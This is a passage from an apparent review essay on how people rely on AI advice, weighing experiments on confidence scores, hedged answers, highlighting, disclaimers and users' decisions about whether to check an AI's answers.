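Zhang and colleagues expected that people who followed high scores more often would also make more accurate decisions, but they found no detectable improvement in accuracy. Participants noticed the scores and trusted them enough to act on them, but they were less accurate than the classifier at every level of confidence. On average, participants got 65% of the cases right alone, and the classifier got 75% right. The cases that were hard for the classifier were also hard for them, so, like the people answering exam questions in Steyvers and colleagues' study, they had no better answer to give when the classifier's was doubtful.

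This can be put as a general condition for questions with two possible answers. For cases with score *s*, let *a(s)* be the share that the AI gets right and *h(s)* the share that the user gets right alone. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so

$$a(s)-h(s)=P(\text{AI right, user wrong}\mid s)-P(\text{user right, AI wrong}\mid s)$$

When the AI is more accurate than the user at a given confidence score (*a(s)* is larger than *h(s)*), a user who goes only by the score should follow the AI in every disagreement at that score. The score can help her do better than always following the AI only if there is some score at which she is more accurate than the AI. In the census experiment, participants were not more accurate than the AI at any score.

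The scores could still have helped by persuading people to follow the classifier when it was very likely to be right, but the possible gain was small. Suppose the classifier is right in 95% of its most confident cases and the user is right in 85% of them. If she adopts its answer whenever they disagree, her accuracy on those cases rises by 10 points. If those cases make up a fifth of the total, as in this experiment, her overall accuracy rises by only 2 points, and by less if she would have followed some of the answers without a score. With 36 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size.

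Newer AI systems have not removed the problem, though the evidence comes from small samples. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify the missing panel in visual puzzles. Each group had 20 participants, who each attempted ten puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Participants without an AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right. Those who saw the AI's answer with its probability for every option got 60.5%, the highest of any group. However, the four groups with AI help ranged only from 53.5% to 60.5%, and statistical tests found no difference between them.

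Participants in this case seem to have left useful information unused. Cohen and colleagues calculated that 69.5% of the puzzles would have been answered correctly under a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Most of the gain would have come from accepting correct AI answers that participants rejected. Participants agreed with the AI on 75.8% of the puzzles it got right, while the rule would have agreed on 95%. Distrust is an unlikely explanation, because participants rated the probabilities 4.42 out of 5 for clarity and 4.54 for trust. They may not have known how large a lead the top option needed before they should defer to the AI. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so the exact size of its advantage is somewhat uncertain.

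They ran a similar test with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and answers from ChatGPT-5. Again the AI was right on six out of ten questions. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its probabilities scored 47.0%. With the probabilities, participants agreed with fewer of the AI's right answers (55.0%, down from 62.5%) but replaced more of its wrong answers with the right one (35.0%, up from 27.5%). These changes almost cancelled out. With 20 people in each group, the changes could be due to chance, but they look more like general caution than a better sense of which answers to reject. Participants also rated their understanding of the AI with the help of the probabilities at only 3.26 out of 5, so some may not have known how to use them.

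Both groups would have scored 60% by copying the AI every time. A third group, which read explanations written by ChatGPT-5, scored 72.5%, so people and the AI together could do considerably better on these questions than either could alone.

A confidence score that simply encouraged doctors to follow an AI more often would help some and harm others. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment rarely changed their minds, although the AI was right in most disagreements, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have improved their results. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) changed their minds much more readily. With a language model's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted its right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, but resisted its wrong advice in only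 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. A score that raised reliance on every answer would lead physicians like these to accept more of the right advice but also more of the wrong advice.

### When the user knows something the AI does not

People often have information that the AI lacks, which should let them improve on its answers. They do give weight to their own judgment. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, with 27 people, each extra point in a participant's initial confidence, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. The user then has to combine her own confidence with the AI's. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) argue in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* that even a perfectly calibrated score can make it impossible to do this well.

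Suppose an AI gives each loan applicant a score, which is its estimate of the chance that they will repay. Approving a bad loan costs as much as rejecting a good one, so a loan officer approves an application if she thinks the chance is above 50%. She can recognise forged payslips, but the AI treats every payslip as genuine and gives some applicants high scores because of forged ones. In the table, her doubts about applicants with an 80% score come from suspicious payslips, while her doubts about those with a 60% score come from vague impressions that don't predict repayment.

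| | AI's score is 60% | AI's score is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Officer is doubtful | 30 of 50 repay (60%) | 8 of 20 repay (40%) |
| Officer is confident | 30 of 50 repay (60%) | 72 of 80 repay (90%) |
| All applicants | 60 of 100 repay | 80 of 100 repay |

The bottom row shows that the AI's scores are perfectly calibrated. But among applicants the officer doubts, those with the higher score are less likely to repay. The best policy is to approve everyone except the 20 applicants she doubts who have a score of 80%, which gives the right decision for 144 of the 200 applicants. An officer who gives more weight to higher scores would instead approve the applicants she doubts if their score is 80% and reject them if it is 60%, and would be right about only 130. She would do better to ignore her doubts and approve everyone, which would be right for 140.

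Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the property that fails here alignment between the AI's confidence and the person's. (The word has nothing to do here with whether an AI shares human values.) Confidence is aligned if, whenever the AI and the person are both at least as confident in one case as in another, the outcome is at least as likely in that case. Write *p(a, h)* for the chance that the outcome occurs when the AI's confidence in it is *a* and the person's is *h*. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule:

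$$\mathrm{MAE}=\max_{a_1\le a_2,\;h_1\le h_2}\bigl[\,p(a_1,h_1)-p(a_2,h_2)\,\bigr]$$

In the loan example, the alignment error is 60% − 40%, or 0.20. The researchers assume that a rational person never becomes less inclined to act when her own confidence or the AI's goes up. Such a person can't follow the best policy in the table, and the researchers showed in earlier theoretical work that the possible loss grows with the alignment error. The assumption is reasonable for someone who knows only her own confidence level and the AI's. But an officer who remembered why she was doubtful could reject the forged applications. And if forged payslips made her much more doubtful than vague impressions did, her confidence would distinguish the two groups and the violation would disappear.

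In an experiment testing whether alignment matters in practice, 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They stated their confidence, saw the AI's confidence that the card was red, and could then change their guess. Three groups of about 100 people had the same calibrated AI but saw different selections of cards. One group saw too few red cards when red was more likely than the AI's score implied, and too many when it was less likely. This pushed participants' confidence in the wrong direction and produced an alignment error of 0.20, compared with 0.06 and 0.10 in the other two groups.

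On average, participants in every group chose red more often when the AI's confidence in red was higher, but some groups benefited more than others. When the first guess was not the best one for the pile, participants in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. When the first guess was already the best one, they were 1 or 2 percentage points more likely to be misled.

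The 15 points may overstate the effect of alignment, because the groups had also seen different selections of cards. A fourth group provides a cleaner test, because its members saw the same cards as the badly aligned group, but with AI scores that the researchers had adjusted using data from another 302 players. The adjustment method, multicalibration, aims to make the scores calibrated at each level of the person's own confidence as well as on average. In the loan example, it would change a score of 80% to 40% for the doubtful applicants and to 90% for the others. In the game, the adjustment reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by about 2 points. The evidence for the gain was strong when the first guess had been the best one and weak when it had not. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from a more precise adjustment, but haven't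 shown one.

The game also hid from participants that the AI's scores contained less information than the 21 cards each of them saw. Its instructions described the AI as seeing the whole pile, with possible errors. Users outside the laboratory might know what an AI lacks, but telling people this may not be enough to help them. Zhang and colleagues gave some participants a classifier that had no data on marital status, the most useful of the eight facts, and highlighted this in the instructions. Those participants followed it about as often as others followed the complete version. That was reasonable, because the missing fact reduced its accuracy only from 84% to 83%. To benefit from knowing what is missing, users have to recognise the particular cases in which it changes the answer.

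## Deciding on an answer that comes with a hedge

In most of the experiments with confidence scores, participants who doubted the AI's answer could only use their own knowledge or guess. A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" can help even users who know nothing about the subject, if it prompts them to look for the answer elsewhere. It can also lead them to reject a correct answer.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

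Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with 404 people in the United States. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources. The researchers chose questions that few laypeople could answer and that a quick search on a popular search engine would not settle. One group had no AI. The others saw answers, with links to sources, attributed to a fictional search engine called "AI system A". The text came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which the researchers had queried in July 2023. They selected questions so that Copilot was right on four and wrong on four.

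The three groups with an AI saw the same answers, except for the hedges. One group saw no hedges. In another, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", in place of "Yes" or "No". In the third, half the answers opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge for each participant, so the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was right.

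When the AI never hedged, participants agreed with 80.9% of its answers and were right 63.9% of the time. When it sometimes used first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, and neither was detectably different from the results without hedges. Participants who had no AI were right 74.2% of the time, and their answers happened to match the AI's on 58.4% of the questions. Unhedged answers therefore raised agreement by 22.5 points, and first-person hedges removed only about a quarter of that increase.

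Hedges placed at random improved accuracy because the AI was right only half the time, while people who did their own research were right about three quarters of the time. Any prompt to do more research was therefore likely to help. Participants without the AI said they had searched the internet for 92.9% of the questions, compared with 19.1% for those who saw only unhedged answers. Participants in the group with first-person hedges reported searching for 34.1% of the questions when the answer was hedged and 23.0% when it wasn't.

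Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but their evidence is mixed. They found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy when they compared the two groups directly. When they compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, impersonal hedges reduced agreement more. Agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% with impersonal hedges, a significant drop, and from 79.5% to 73.4% with first-person hedges, which was not significant.

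Both results would make sense if first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers, while impersonal hedges mostly affected the answers they appeared in. Participants who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future, and they more often attributed the expressed uncertainty to the system's own limitations. But the groups had only 92 and 94 members, so the difference in pattern could also be due to chance.

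The sample was probably more attentive than ordinary users. The researchers discarded 252 of 656 completed responses that showed signs of bots, carelessness or very fast answering, and about nine in ten of the remaining participants in the hedged groups said they had noticed the hedges.

### What a hedge costs when the answer is right

The overall gain in accuracy combines a gain when the AI is wrong with a possible loss when it is right. Kim and colleagues separated the two in an analysis they had not planned before collecting the data. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time without a hedge and 52.0% with one, a gain of 8.4 percentage points. When the AI's answer was right, their accuracy was 92.9% without a hedge and 89.2% with one, a loss of 3.7 points.

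Whether a hedge pays therefore depends on how many of the hedged answers are wrong. If *w* is that share, *g* is the gain on wrong answers and *l* is the loss on right ones, hedging raises accuracy when

$$w\,g>(1-w)\,l,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad w>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

The threshold for first-person hedges is 3.7/12.1, or about 31%. Impersonal hedges produced a larger gain on wrong answers (from 32.8% to 48.0%) but also a larger loss on right ones (from 94.8% to 83.1%), so their threshold is about 44%. These thresholds are rough because they come from eight questions and because the paper gives two values for one of the inputs, 92.9% in the figure and 92.2% in the text. With the lower value, the threshold for first-person hedges would be about 26%.

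Half of the hedged answers in the experiment were wrong, so hedging at random was worthwhile. On these estimates, it would not be worthwhile for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, because a first-person hedge placed at random would lower accuracy by about 2.5 points on the answers that carried it. To reach the 31% threshold, the AI would have to hedge about four times as often when it was wrong as when it was right. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong and the AI hedged 20, for example, at least seven of the wrong answers would have to be among those 20. For impersonal hedges, the AI would have to hedge about seven times as often when it was wrong. As AI systems become more accurate, their hedges therefore have to separate wrong answers from right ones more reliably to be worthwhile.

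The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting wrong advice about a drug does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the gain on wrong answers counts five times as much, and the threshold for first-person hedges falls from 31% to about 8%. But hedges can take up time. Participants spent an average of 2.23 minutes on questions with impersonal hedges and 1.84 minutes on questions without them.

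The comparison between groups is more favourable to hedging, since it shows no loss of accuracy on right answers. The table's columns for right and wrong answers give Kim and colleagues' estimates of participants' accuracy, and the last column combines them for an AI that is wrong on 10% of questions.

| | AI right | AI wrong | AI wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 77% |
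| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 83% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 84% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 86% |

The two comparisons disagree because they use different baselines. The 3.7-point loss is the difference between hedged and unhedged answers from an AI that sometimes hedges. But if hedges make people more careful in general, they also improve decisions about that AI's unhedged answers. There is some sign of this in the first-person group, where participants were right 43.6% of the time when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The figure in the impersonal group was 32.8%, so impersonal hedges seem to have had no such effect. The comparison between groups is more useful for deciding whether an AI should ever hedge, while the comparison within groups is more useful for choosing which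 answers to hedge.

By the table's estimates, one of the experiment's main findings would also reverse if the AI were more accurate. Access to the AI lowered participants' accuracy from 74.2% to 63.9% because the AI was wrong so often. For an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the same estimates give an accuracy of about 83% with access and 77% without. Unhedged answers improve accuracy if the AI is wrong on fewer than about 25% of questions, and answers with first-person hedges improve it if the AI is wrong on fewer than about 42%.

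This reweighting assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI in the same way, which is doubtful. People who had used an AI that was nearly always right might follow it more readily and search less, and so do better on its right answers and worse on its wrong ones. The three-point advantage of first-person hedges in the last column is also uncertain, because half of it comes from the difference between 88.5% and 90.2% on the AI's right answers, which could easily be chance. The effect on wrong answers is larger and easier to explain, but people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

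### Why hedges had a larger effect in a trivia game

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a far stronger response to hedges. Their participants played a game about the capitals of little-known countries. An AI agent called Marvin began each answer with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". The researchers took these phrases from the output of real language models. Participants never saw which city Marvin named, and had to choose between relying on him and saying they would look up the answer later. Twenty-five people each made 106 of these choices.

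When the AI system, Marvin, hedged, participants chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and also when it used a plain statement such as "The answer is", so they treated an answer with no sign of confidence as a confident one.

That is a reasonable way to read someone who hedges when in doubt, but the language models of the time rarely hedged unless prompted, perhaps partly because the people who rate answers for training prefer unhedged ones. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023 to express their certainty on multiple-choice exam questions, the hedges did carry information: hedged answers were right 32% of the time, and answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. Since 68% of the hedged answers were wrong, those hedges would have been well worth showing by the thresholds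 from the medical experiment. But 47% of the "certain" answers were wrong too, which is above both thresholds, so by that standard the models should have hedged those as well.

Hedges cut reliance by about 80 percentage points in the game, but cut agreement by only 6 to 14 points in the medical experiment. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in design, including how reliance was defined. A player who chose to look up the answer counted as not relying on Marvin, whereas a participant in the medical experiment who looked up the answer and found that the AI was right counted as agreeing with it. Even people in that experiment who never saw the AI's answers agreed with them 58.4% of the time, so agreement could hardly have fallen to 10%. How often participants said they had used the AI's answer is closer to the game's measure. Hedges reduced this by 16 to 17 points, still a much smaller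 effect than in the game.

Participants in the medical experiment also had more to go on than the hedge, because they saw a paragraph of explanation with links to sources. A well-written explanation can make an answer convincing however it opens. In the game, only the question and the phrase varied, and seeing dozens of such phrases in a row probably drew more attention to the wording.

Choosing to look up an answer also took no effort in the game, because players never had to do the looking up. In the medical experiment it took time and effort, so a participant could somewhat doubt an answer and still reasonably accept it. The game is better evidence of how people rank the phrases than of how often they will act on a hedge when checking takes time and effort.

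The result seems not to have depended on hiding Marvin's answers. In another version of the game, 25 new participants saw the full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up instead. Marvin always expressed certainty when he was right and hedged when he was wrong. In the early rounds, participants relied on 94% of the certain answers and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and 1%.

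These participants could see a city's name, but still had no explanation or sources to weigh against the phrase. Zhou and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which may have removed some who tried but ignored the hedges. The result shows that people can learn to use hedges almost perfectly when the hedges are perfectly informative and feedback is immediate, but users of real chatbots have neither advantage.

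### The same phrase in different contexts

Phrases of moderate strength, such as "I think it's" and "I'm pretty sure it's", are more open to interpretation than outright certainty or a strong hedge. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of game in three further experiments to examine what else affects whether people rely on these phrases. They recruited 50 people for each experiment and again hid the agents' answers.

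In one experiment, each participant played with two agents that both used phrases of middling confidence in 20 of their 30 answers. In the other ten, one agent expressed certainty and the other hedged strongly. Participants relied on the middling phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the hedging agent, and 20 points more often when the phrase was "I'm pretty sure it's". Yet they considered the hedging agent less competent (2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35), and 39.8% would have played with it again, compared with 74% for the confident agent.

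People seem to have judged each phrase against the other phrases the same agent used. "I think it's" sounds doubtful from an agent that is often certain and fairly confident from one that usually hedges. Similarly, in the experiments with confidence scores, people used the scores to rank one classifier's predictions but were hardly more likely to follow a more confident classifier. If this is how people read hedges, a developer who makes a chatbot hedge more often may also make its phrases of middling confidence more persuasive, even though their accuracy hasn't changed. Two chatbots could both use "I think it's" only when they had a 60% chance of being right, and the same person would then rely more on the one that hedged more often.

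The average difference of five points is less certain than reported. The significance test appears to treat 1,000 random resamplings of the data as separate observations, which makes almost any difference look conclusive. With 50 people making 20 such choices for each agent, a five-point difference is plausible but could be partly due to chance.

Reliance also depended on the subject of the question. When an agent hedged strongly, participants relied on 12% to 15% of its answers about mathematics and algebra, but only 6% to 7% of those about philosophy, religion and law. For phrases expressing middling confidence, the ranges were 59% to 60% and 50% to 53%, respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect computers to be good at calculation. If an AI uses the same phrase in every subject but is more accurate in mathematics, users should rely on it more there. But they risk carrying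 over their expectations of calculators to an AI with different strengths.

The effect of a greeting is harder to defend, because a greeting has no obvious connection with whether an answer is right. Adding a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" to an answer raised reliance by 1.7 points on average. The paper also reports that reliance differed by about 30% between people who formed different impressions of how competent the greeting agent was, but this is a correlation, and the greetings themselves had only the 1.7-point effect.

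The phrase itself affects reliance much more than any of these influences. In the experiment with two agents, participants relied on expressions of certainty 95.2% of the time and on strong hedges 9.6% of the time. Context shifted their reliance on phrases of intermediate confidence within that range.

There may also be a best amount of hedging. In one experiment, 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with advice that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the advice was accurate. Players may have ignored very weak hedges and dismissed advice with very strong ones. But Codenames depends on associations between words, and players have nowhere to look up the answer, so the best level of hedging might be quite different for medical questions.

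### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

A developer who wants people to be more cautious could also attach the same warning to every answer, highlight doubtful words, or make the user work out the answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared these three methods in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant attempted two difficult logic questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice on the LSAT questions was right about half the time.

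Participants in the control group saw the AI's answer and explanation. Another group saw the same text followed by a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third group saw the text with words highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was below about 61%. The last group saw an argument for the AI's answer that never stated the answer outright.

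The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when it conflicted with their own.

| | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Answer not stated | 58% | 37% |

People in the control group followed right advice only slightly more often than wrong advice. Highlighting and withholding the answer both significantly reduced overreliance. Participants in those groups also followed less of the right advice, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer led to a statistically significant improvement in the ratio between following right and wrong advice.

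The disclaimer's success is surprising, because it was identical on every answer and so didn't indicate which ones were wrong. It could have helped by making people reread the question, but there is a good chance that the result is a fluke. Bo and colleagues tested this ratio 12 times, once for each method on the LSAT questions and three times for each on the jars, using different definitions of reliance. Only one test was significant, with a *p*-value of 0.04. Even if none of the methods worked, one such result in 12 would not be unusual.

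None of the methods detectably improved the ratio for the jars. The researchers left out the last step of the AI's calculation for the group that had to work out the answer. People in that group adjusted their estimates towards bad advice less often (57% of the time, down from 85%), but also towards good advice (67%, down from 91%). Many of them probably didn't bother to finish the calculation.

Highlighting was a poor substitute for a hedge. Participants who saw it rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and said it had made them less confident. A hedge at the start of an answer applies to its conclusion, but highlighting marks individual words, so the reader has to work out whether doubt about those words affects the conclusion.

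Asking people to answer alone first may have reduced the effect of all three methods. Bo and colleagues did this so that participants would engage with the questions, as a student might before consulting a chatbot, but they acknowledge that it can by itself discourage people from accepting advice too quickly. Participants in the medical experiment saw the AI's answer straight away, so there was more overreliance for a hedge to reduce.

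Even the reductions in overreliance did not detectably improve participants' answers to the LSAT questions. Participants had been right only 36% of the time before seeing any advice, so those who rejected a wrong answer from the AI often kept their own wrong answer. The researchers had also asked them not to consult other sources, whereas people in the medical experiment could search the internet if they doubted the AI. Even participants who took the disclaimer seriously therefore had no way to verify the advice.

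## Deciding whether to check the answer

A user who half believes an AI's answer can check it before she accepts or rejects it. Checking is a separate choice because it depends on different costs. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, *k* the cost of a check, and *d* the chance that the check exposes an error if there is one. For an answer that she would otherwise accept, checking pays when

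$$(1-p)\,d\,L>k,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad 1-p>\frac{k}{d\,L}$$

Suppose a user would lose an hour by relying on a wrong answer and can check the answer in five minutes. If the check always exposes an error, she should check whenever the chance of error is above one in twelve, or about 8%. She should therefore check an answer that is 90% likely to be right, even though she would accept it if she had no way to check. If the check exposes only half of all errors, the threshold doubles to about 17%, and she should accept the same answer unchecked.

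Agreement with the AI therefore says little about checking, since a user may check a right answer and then accept it.

### Spending a limited number of checks

Without guidance about where errors are likely to be, checking a long answer takes a lot of work. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) puts numbers on this with a model in which a document is as likely to be sound as to contain a given number of false claims. A user checks *b* of its *n* claims. If *f* claims are false and she picks at random, the chance that she misses all of them is

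$$\binom{n-f}{b}\bigg/\binom{n}{b}$$

If a document with ten claims may contain two false ones, a reader has to check five claims and find nothing wrong before the document is at least 80% likely to be sound. If the document has 80 claims and may contain two false ones, the reader has to check 40. To reach 90%, the reader has to check seven claims in the short document and 53 in the long one.

Confidence scores could reduce this work. If any false claims among the 80 were always among the 20 with the lowest scores, checking ten of those 20 at random would be enough to reach 80%. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, assumes that reviewers start with the items for which the tool states the least confidence. If a tool states no confidence, they have no order to follow. The paper also cautions against estimating how much work the scores save by using a cut-off chosen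 after the errors are known, because no real reviewer could do as well.

Some users say they would use an AI system's confidence to decide how much to check. One of the young people Warren and colleagues interviewed said it could show him "how much research I should put in myself". But many people may always check, or never check, out of habit. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with six questions, 82 participants consulted sources outside the AI system on every question and 63 did so on none. These were the two most common patterns, and people who follow either one aren't choosing which answers to check. The questions may also have given them little reason to check some answers and not others.

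### Three ways of showing uncertainty

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang recorded how people checked an AI's answers. Their 192 American participants, most of them graduates and none with a medical job, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. They saw answers from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Each answer came with links to sources and a Google search panel, and the software logged clicks and searches.

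The researchers divided participants into four groups of 48 and based every display on the same answers. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single percentage below the answer, such as "Uncertainty: 87.0%", which the model had generated when asked for a number. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw words shaded red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

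Word highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so highlighting didn't help people tell when the AI was right. The other displays did not detectably change agreement.

The diagram with a score for each step had its main effect on checking. Participants who saw it clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information, and they searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Neither the single score nor word highlighting detectably changed clicks or searches. No display improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it. (These differences could easily be chance.)

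The increase in agreement from highlighting is hard to reconcile with other studies. Highlighting reduced agreement in Bo and colleagues' experiment with law school questions. Spatharioti (2023) reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* that colour-coded highlighting helped people spot wrong information and improved their decisions about products. One possible explanation for the medical result is that a few red words make the rest of a long answer look reliable. One participant reported wanting to double-check when many words were red, which suggests that an answer with little red seemed to need less checking. The result may also be due to chance, because the researchers compared three displays with the control group on about ten measures and could expect one or two significant differences even if the displays had no effect. The drop in checking is more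 convincing because it is larger and appears in both clicks and searches.

### Why a score for each step might reduce checking

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants judged the answer from the step-by-step scores in the diagram instead of looking for outside evidence. Participants who saw the diagram were more likely than the control group to say they had based their answers on the AI (74.3% compared with 67.5%). In the final survey, 12 of them explained why they had not verified answers, compared with five people who saw the single score and four who saw highlighting. One person's reason was that the AI had already summarised the key information.

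That reason has nothing to do with uncertainty, and it suggests another explanation. Participants may have checked less because the arguments seemed thorough. The diagram showed the arguments as well as the percentages scoring them, and no group saw the arguments without the percentages.

*Show me the evidence* comes closest to supplying the missing comparison. In that fact-checking experiment, every group saw the AI's certainty score, but only some participants also read a plain-language explanation. Those who read one used the documents behind the AI's verdict less often, though they still turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. The explanation is a likelier cause of this drop than the score. Explanations could also account for much of the drop in the medical experiment.

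The three medical displays also used different estimates of uncertainty. The highlighting came from token probabilities, and the single score was a number the model stated. For the diagram, the researchers took stated numbers for the central claim and each argument and adjusted them with a separate method. They defend using different estimates because each level of detail has its own methods in practice, and they reviewed the answers to remove obvious conflicts between displays. The experiment therefore reasonably compares three features that a developer might build, but it can't establish that the level of detail caused the differences between them.

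It is also unclear whether the diagram made people feel safer. Participants who saw it rated their confidence in the AI's answers at 3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.58 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. They were less confident in their own final answers (3.96, compared with 4.25), perhaps because they had checked less. They did not finish detectably faster, so they may have spent the time they would have used for checking on reading the diagram.

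### Whether checking moved toward the wrong answers

A drop in checking would be good if people skipped only unnecessary checks. The table shows clicks and searches separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. The paper labels the figures as percentages of questions.

| | Link clicks, AI right | Link clicks, AI wrong | Searches, AI right | Searches, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty display | 39.3 | 85.1 | 26.5 | 33.2 |
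| One score per answer | 47.5 | 66.7 | 21.7 | 33.3 |
| Score per step | 20.2 | 36.6 | 14.8 | 31.6 |
| Highlighted words | 37.6 | 60.8 | 35.4 | 37.2 |

The link clicks show no sign that the displays helped people focus their checking on wrong answers. Wrong answers received 68% of clicks from people without a display, and only 58% to 64% from people with one. However, the click figures look unreliable. One figure in the table, 85.1, has a confidence interval that extends above 100%, so the table may be counting clicks per 100 answers. The text of the paper gives much lower rates for the step-by-step display (11.8% and 20.4%), and it reports no significant difference between right and wrong answers in the group without a display.

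The search figures are more consistent and more encouraging. People who saw a score for each step searched on about half as many of the right answers as the control group did, but on almost as many of the wrong ones, as we would expect if they were directing their checks well. The difference between right and wrong answers was statistically significant in that group but not in the control group. This doesn't show that the two groups differed from each other, however, and the paper reports no significant difference between them for searches. Even if the improvement was real, the step-by-step arguments could have caused it rather than the scores, since they may make a weak case easier to notice.

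The single uncertainty scores were better guides to which answers to check than people's behaviour suggests. The four wrong answers had scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while two of the four right ones had scores of 21% and 7%. A user who checked only answers with a score above 50% would have checked three of the wrong answers and at most two of the right ones. Yet people who saw the scores agreed with 55.1% of the wrong answers, slightly more than the control group did. The scores don't fit Villavicencio and colleagues' suggestion that overconfident estimates may explain why accuracy did not improve.

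Some participants may have misread the display, in which a longer bar and a higher percentage meant more doubt. Others said they did not know where the numbers came from. The answers also remained assertive in their wording. One answer, about when an American regulator approved a drug, had an uncertainty score of 87% but still explained why the regulator had supposedly acted in that order.

Another explanation is that checking the answers often failed to expose errors. The questions were hard to settle with a search, and some participants found that the AI's links were broken or irrelevant. One person described verifying answers carefully and still got only half of them right. If checks rarely expose errors (a low *d* in the formula above), skipping them does little harm. The step-by-step display reduced link clicks by 24 percentage points, but accuracy was only about one point lower. The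 same drop in checking could do much more harm where a quick look at a reliable source would settle the question.

The participants also had less reason to change their behavior than many ordinary users. Even without an uncertainty display, they reported doing their own web searches for about half of the questions, and many said they already knew that AI systems make mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who saw only unhedged answers rarely searched, and hedges were associated with somewhat more searching.

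### General warnings and doubts about one answer

Most chatbots carry a standing warning that AI can make mistakes. Such a warning may lead people to check more answers, but it doesn't indicate which ones to check. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a user checks 20 at random. If her checks always expose errors, she will find two on average. If a general warning leads her to check 40, she will find four on average. If the AI instead hedges 20 answers, seven of which are wrong, she can find all seven by checking only those.

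In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed warnings would work better. Their 500 American participants all read the same five conversations in which ChatGPT answered health questions. For 116 of them, the only warning was the usual line at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first read a series of cards about particular risks, with examples of bad responses and explanations of what was wrong. Some cards covered the risks of language models in general and others risks to health, and some participants also read about how the models work.

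The cards reduced average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks reduced trust more than general ones. But participants did not become more confident in deciding when to use AI. They rated their confidence at 3.85 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.97 for people who saw only the standard line, and the difference was not statistically significant. Explaining how the models work made no detectable difference to this confidence either.

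In written comments, many participants said that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. This is understandable, because the cards contained nothing about whether a particular answer was likely to be wrong. Reading the cards did make participants less favourable to AI, relative to a traditional web search, for medical questions and for help with living with an impairment, but not for emotional companionship. A warning can therefore help people decide which questions to ask an AI, even if it doesn't help them decide which of its answers to rely on.

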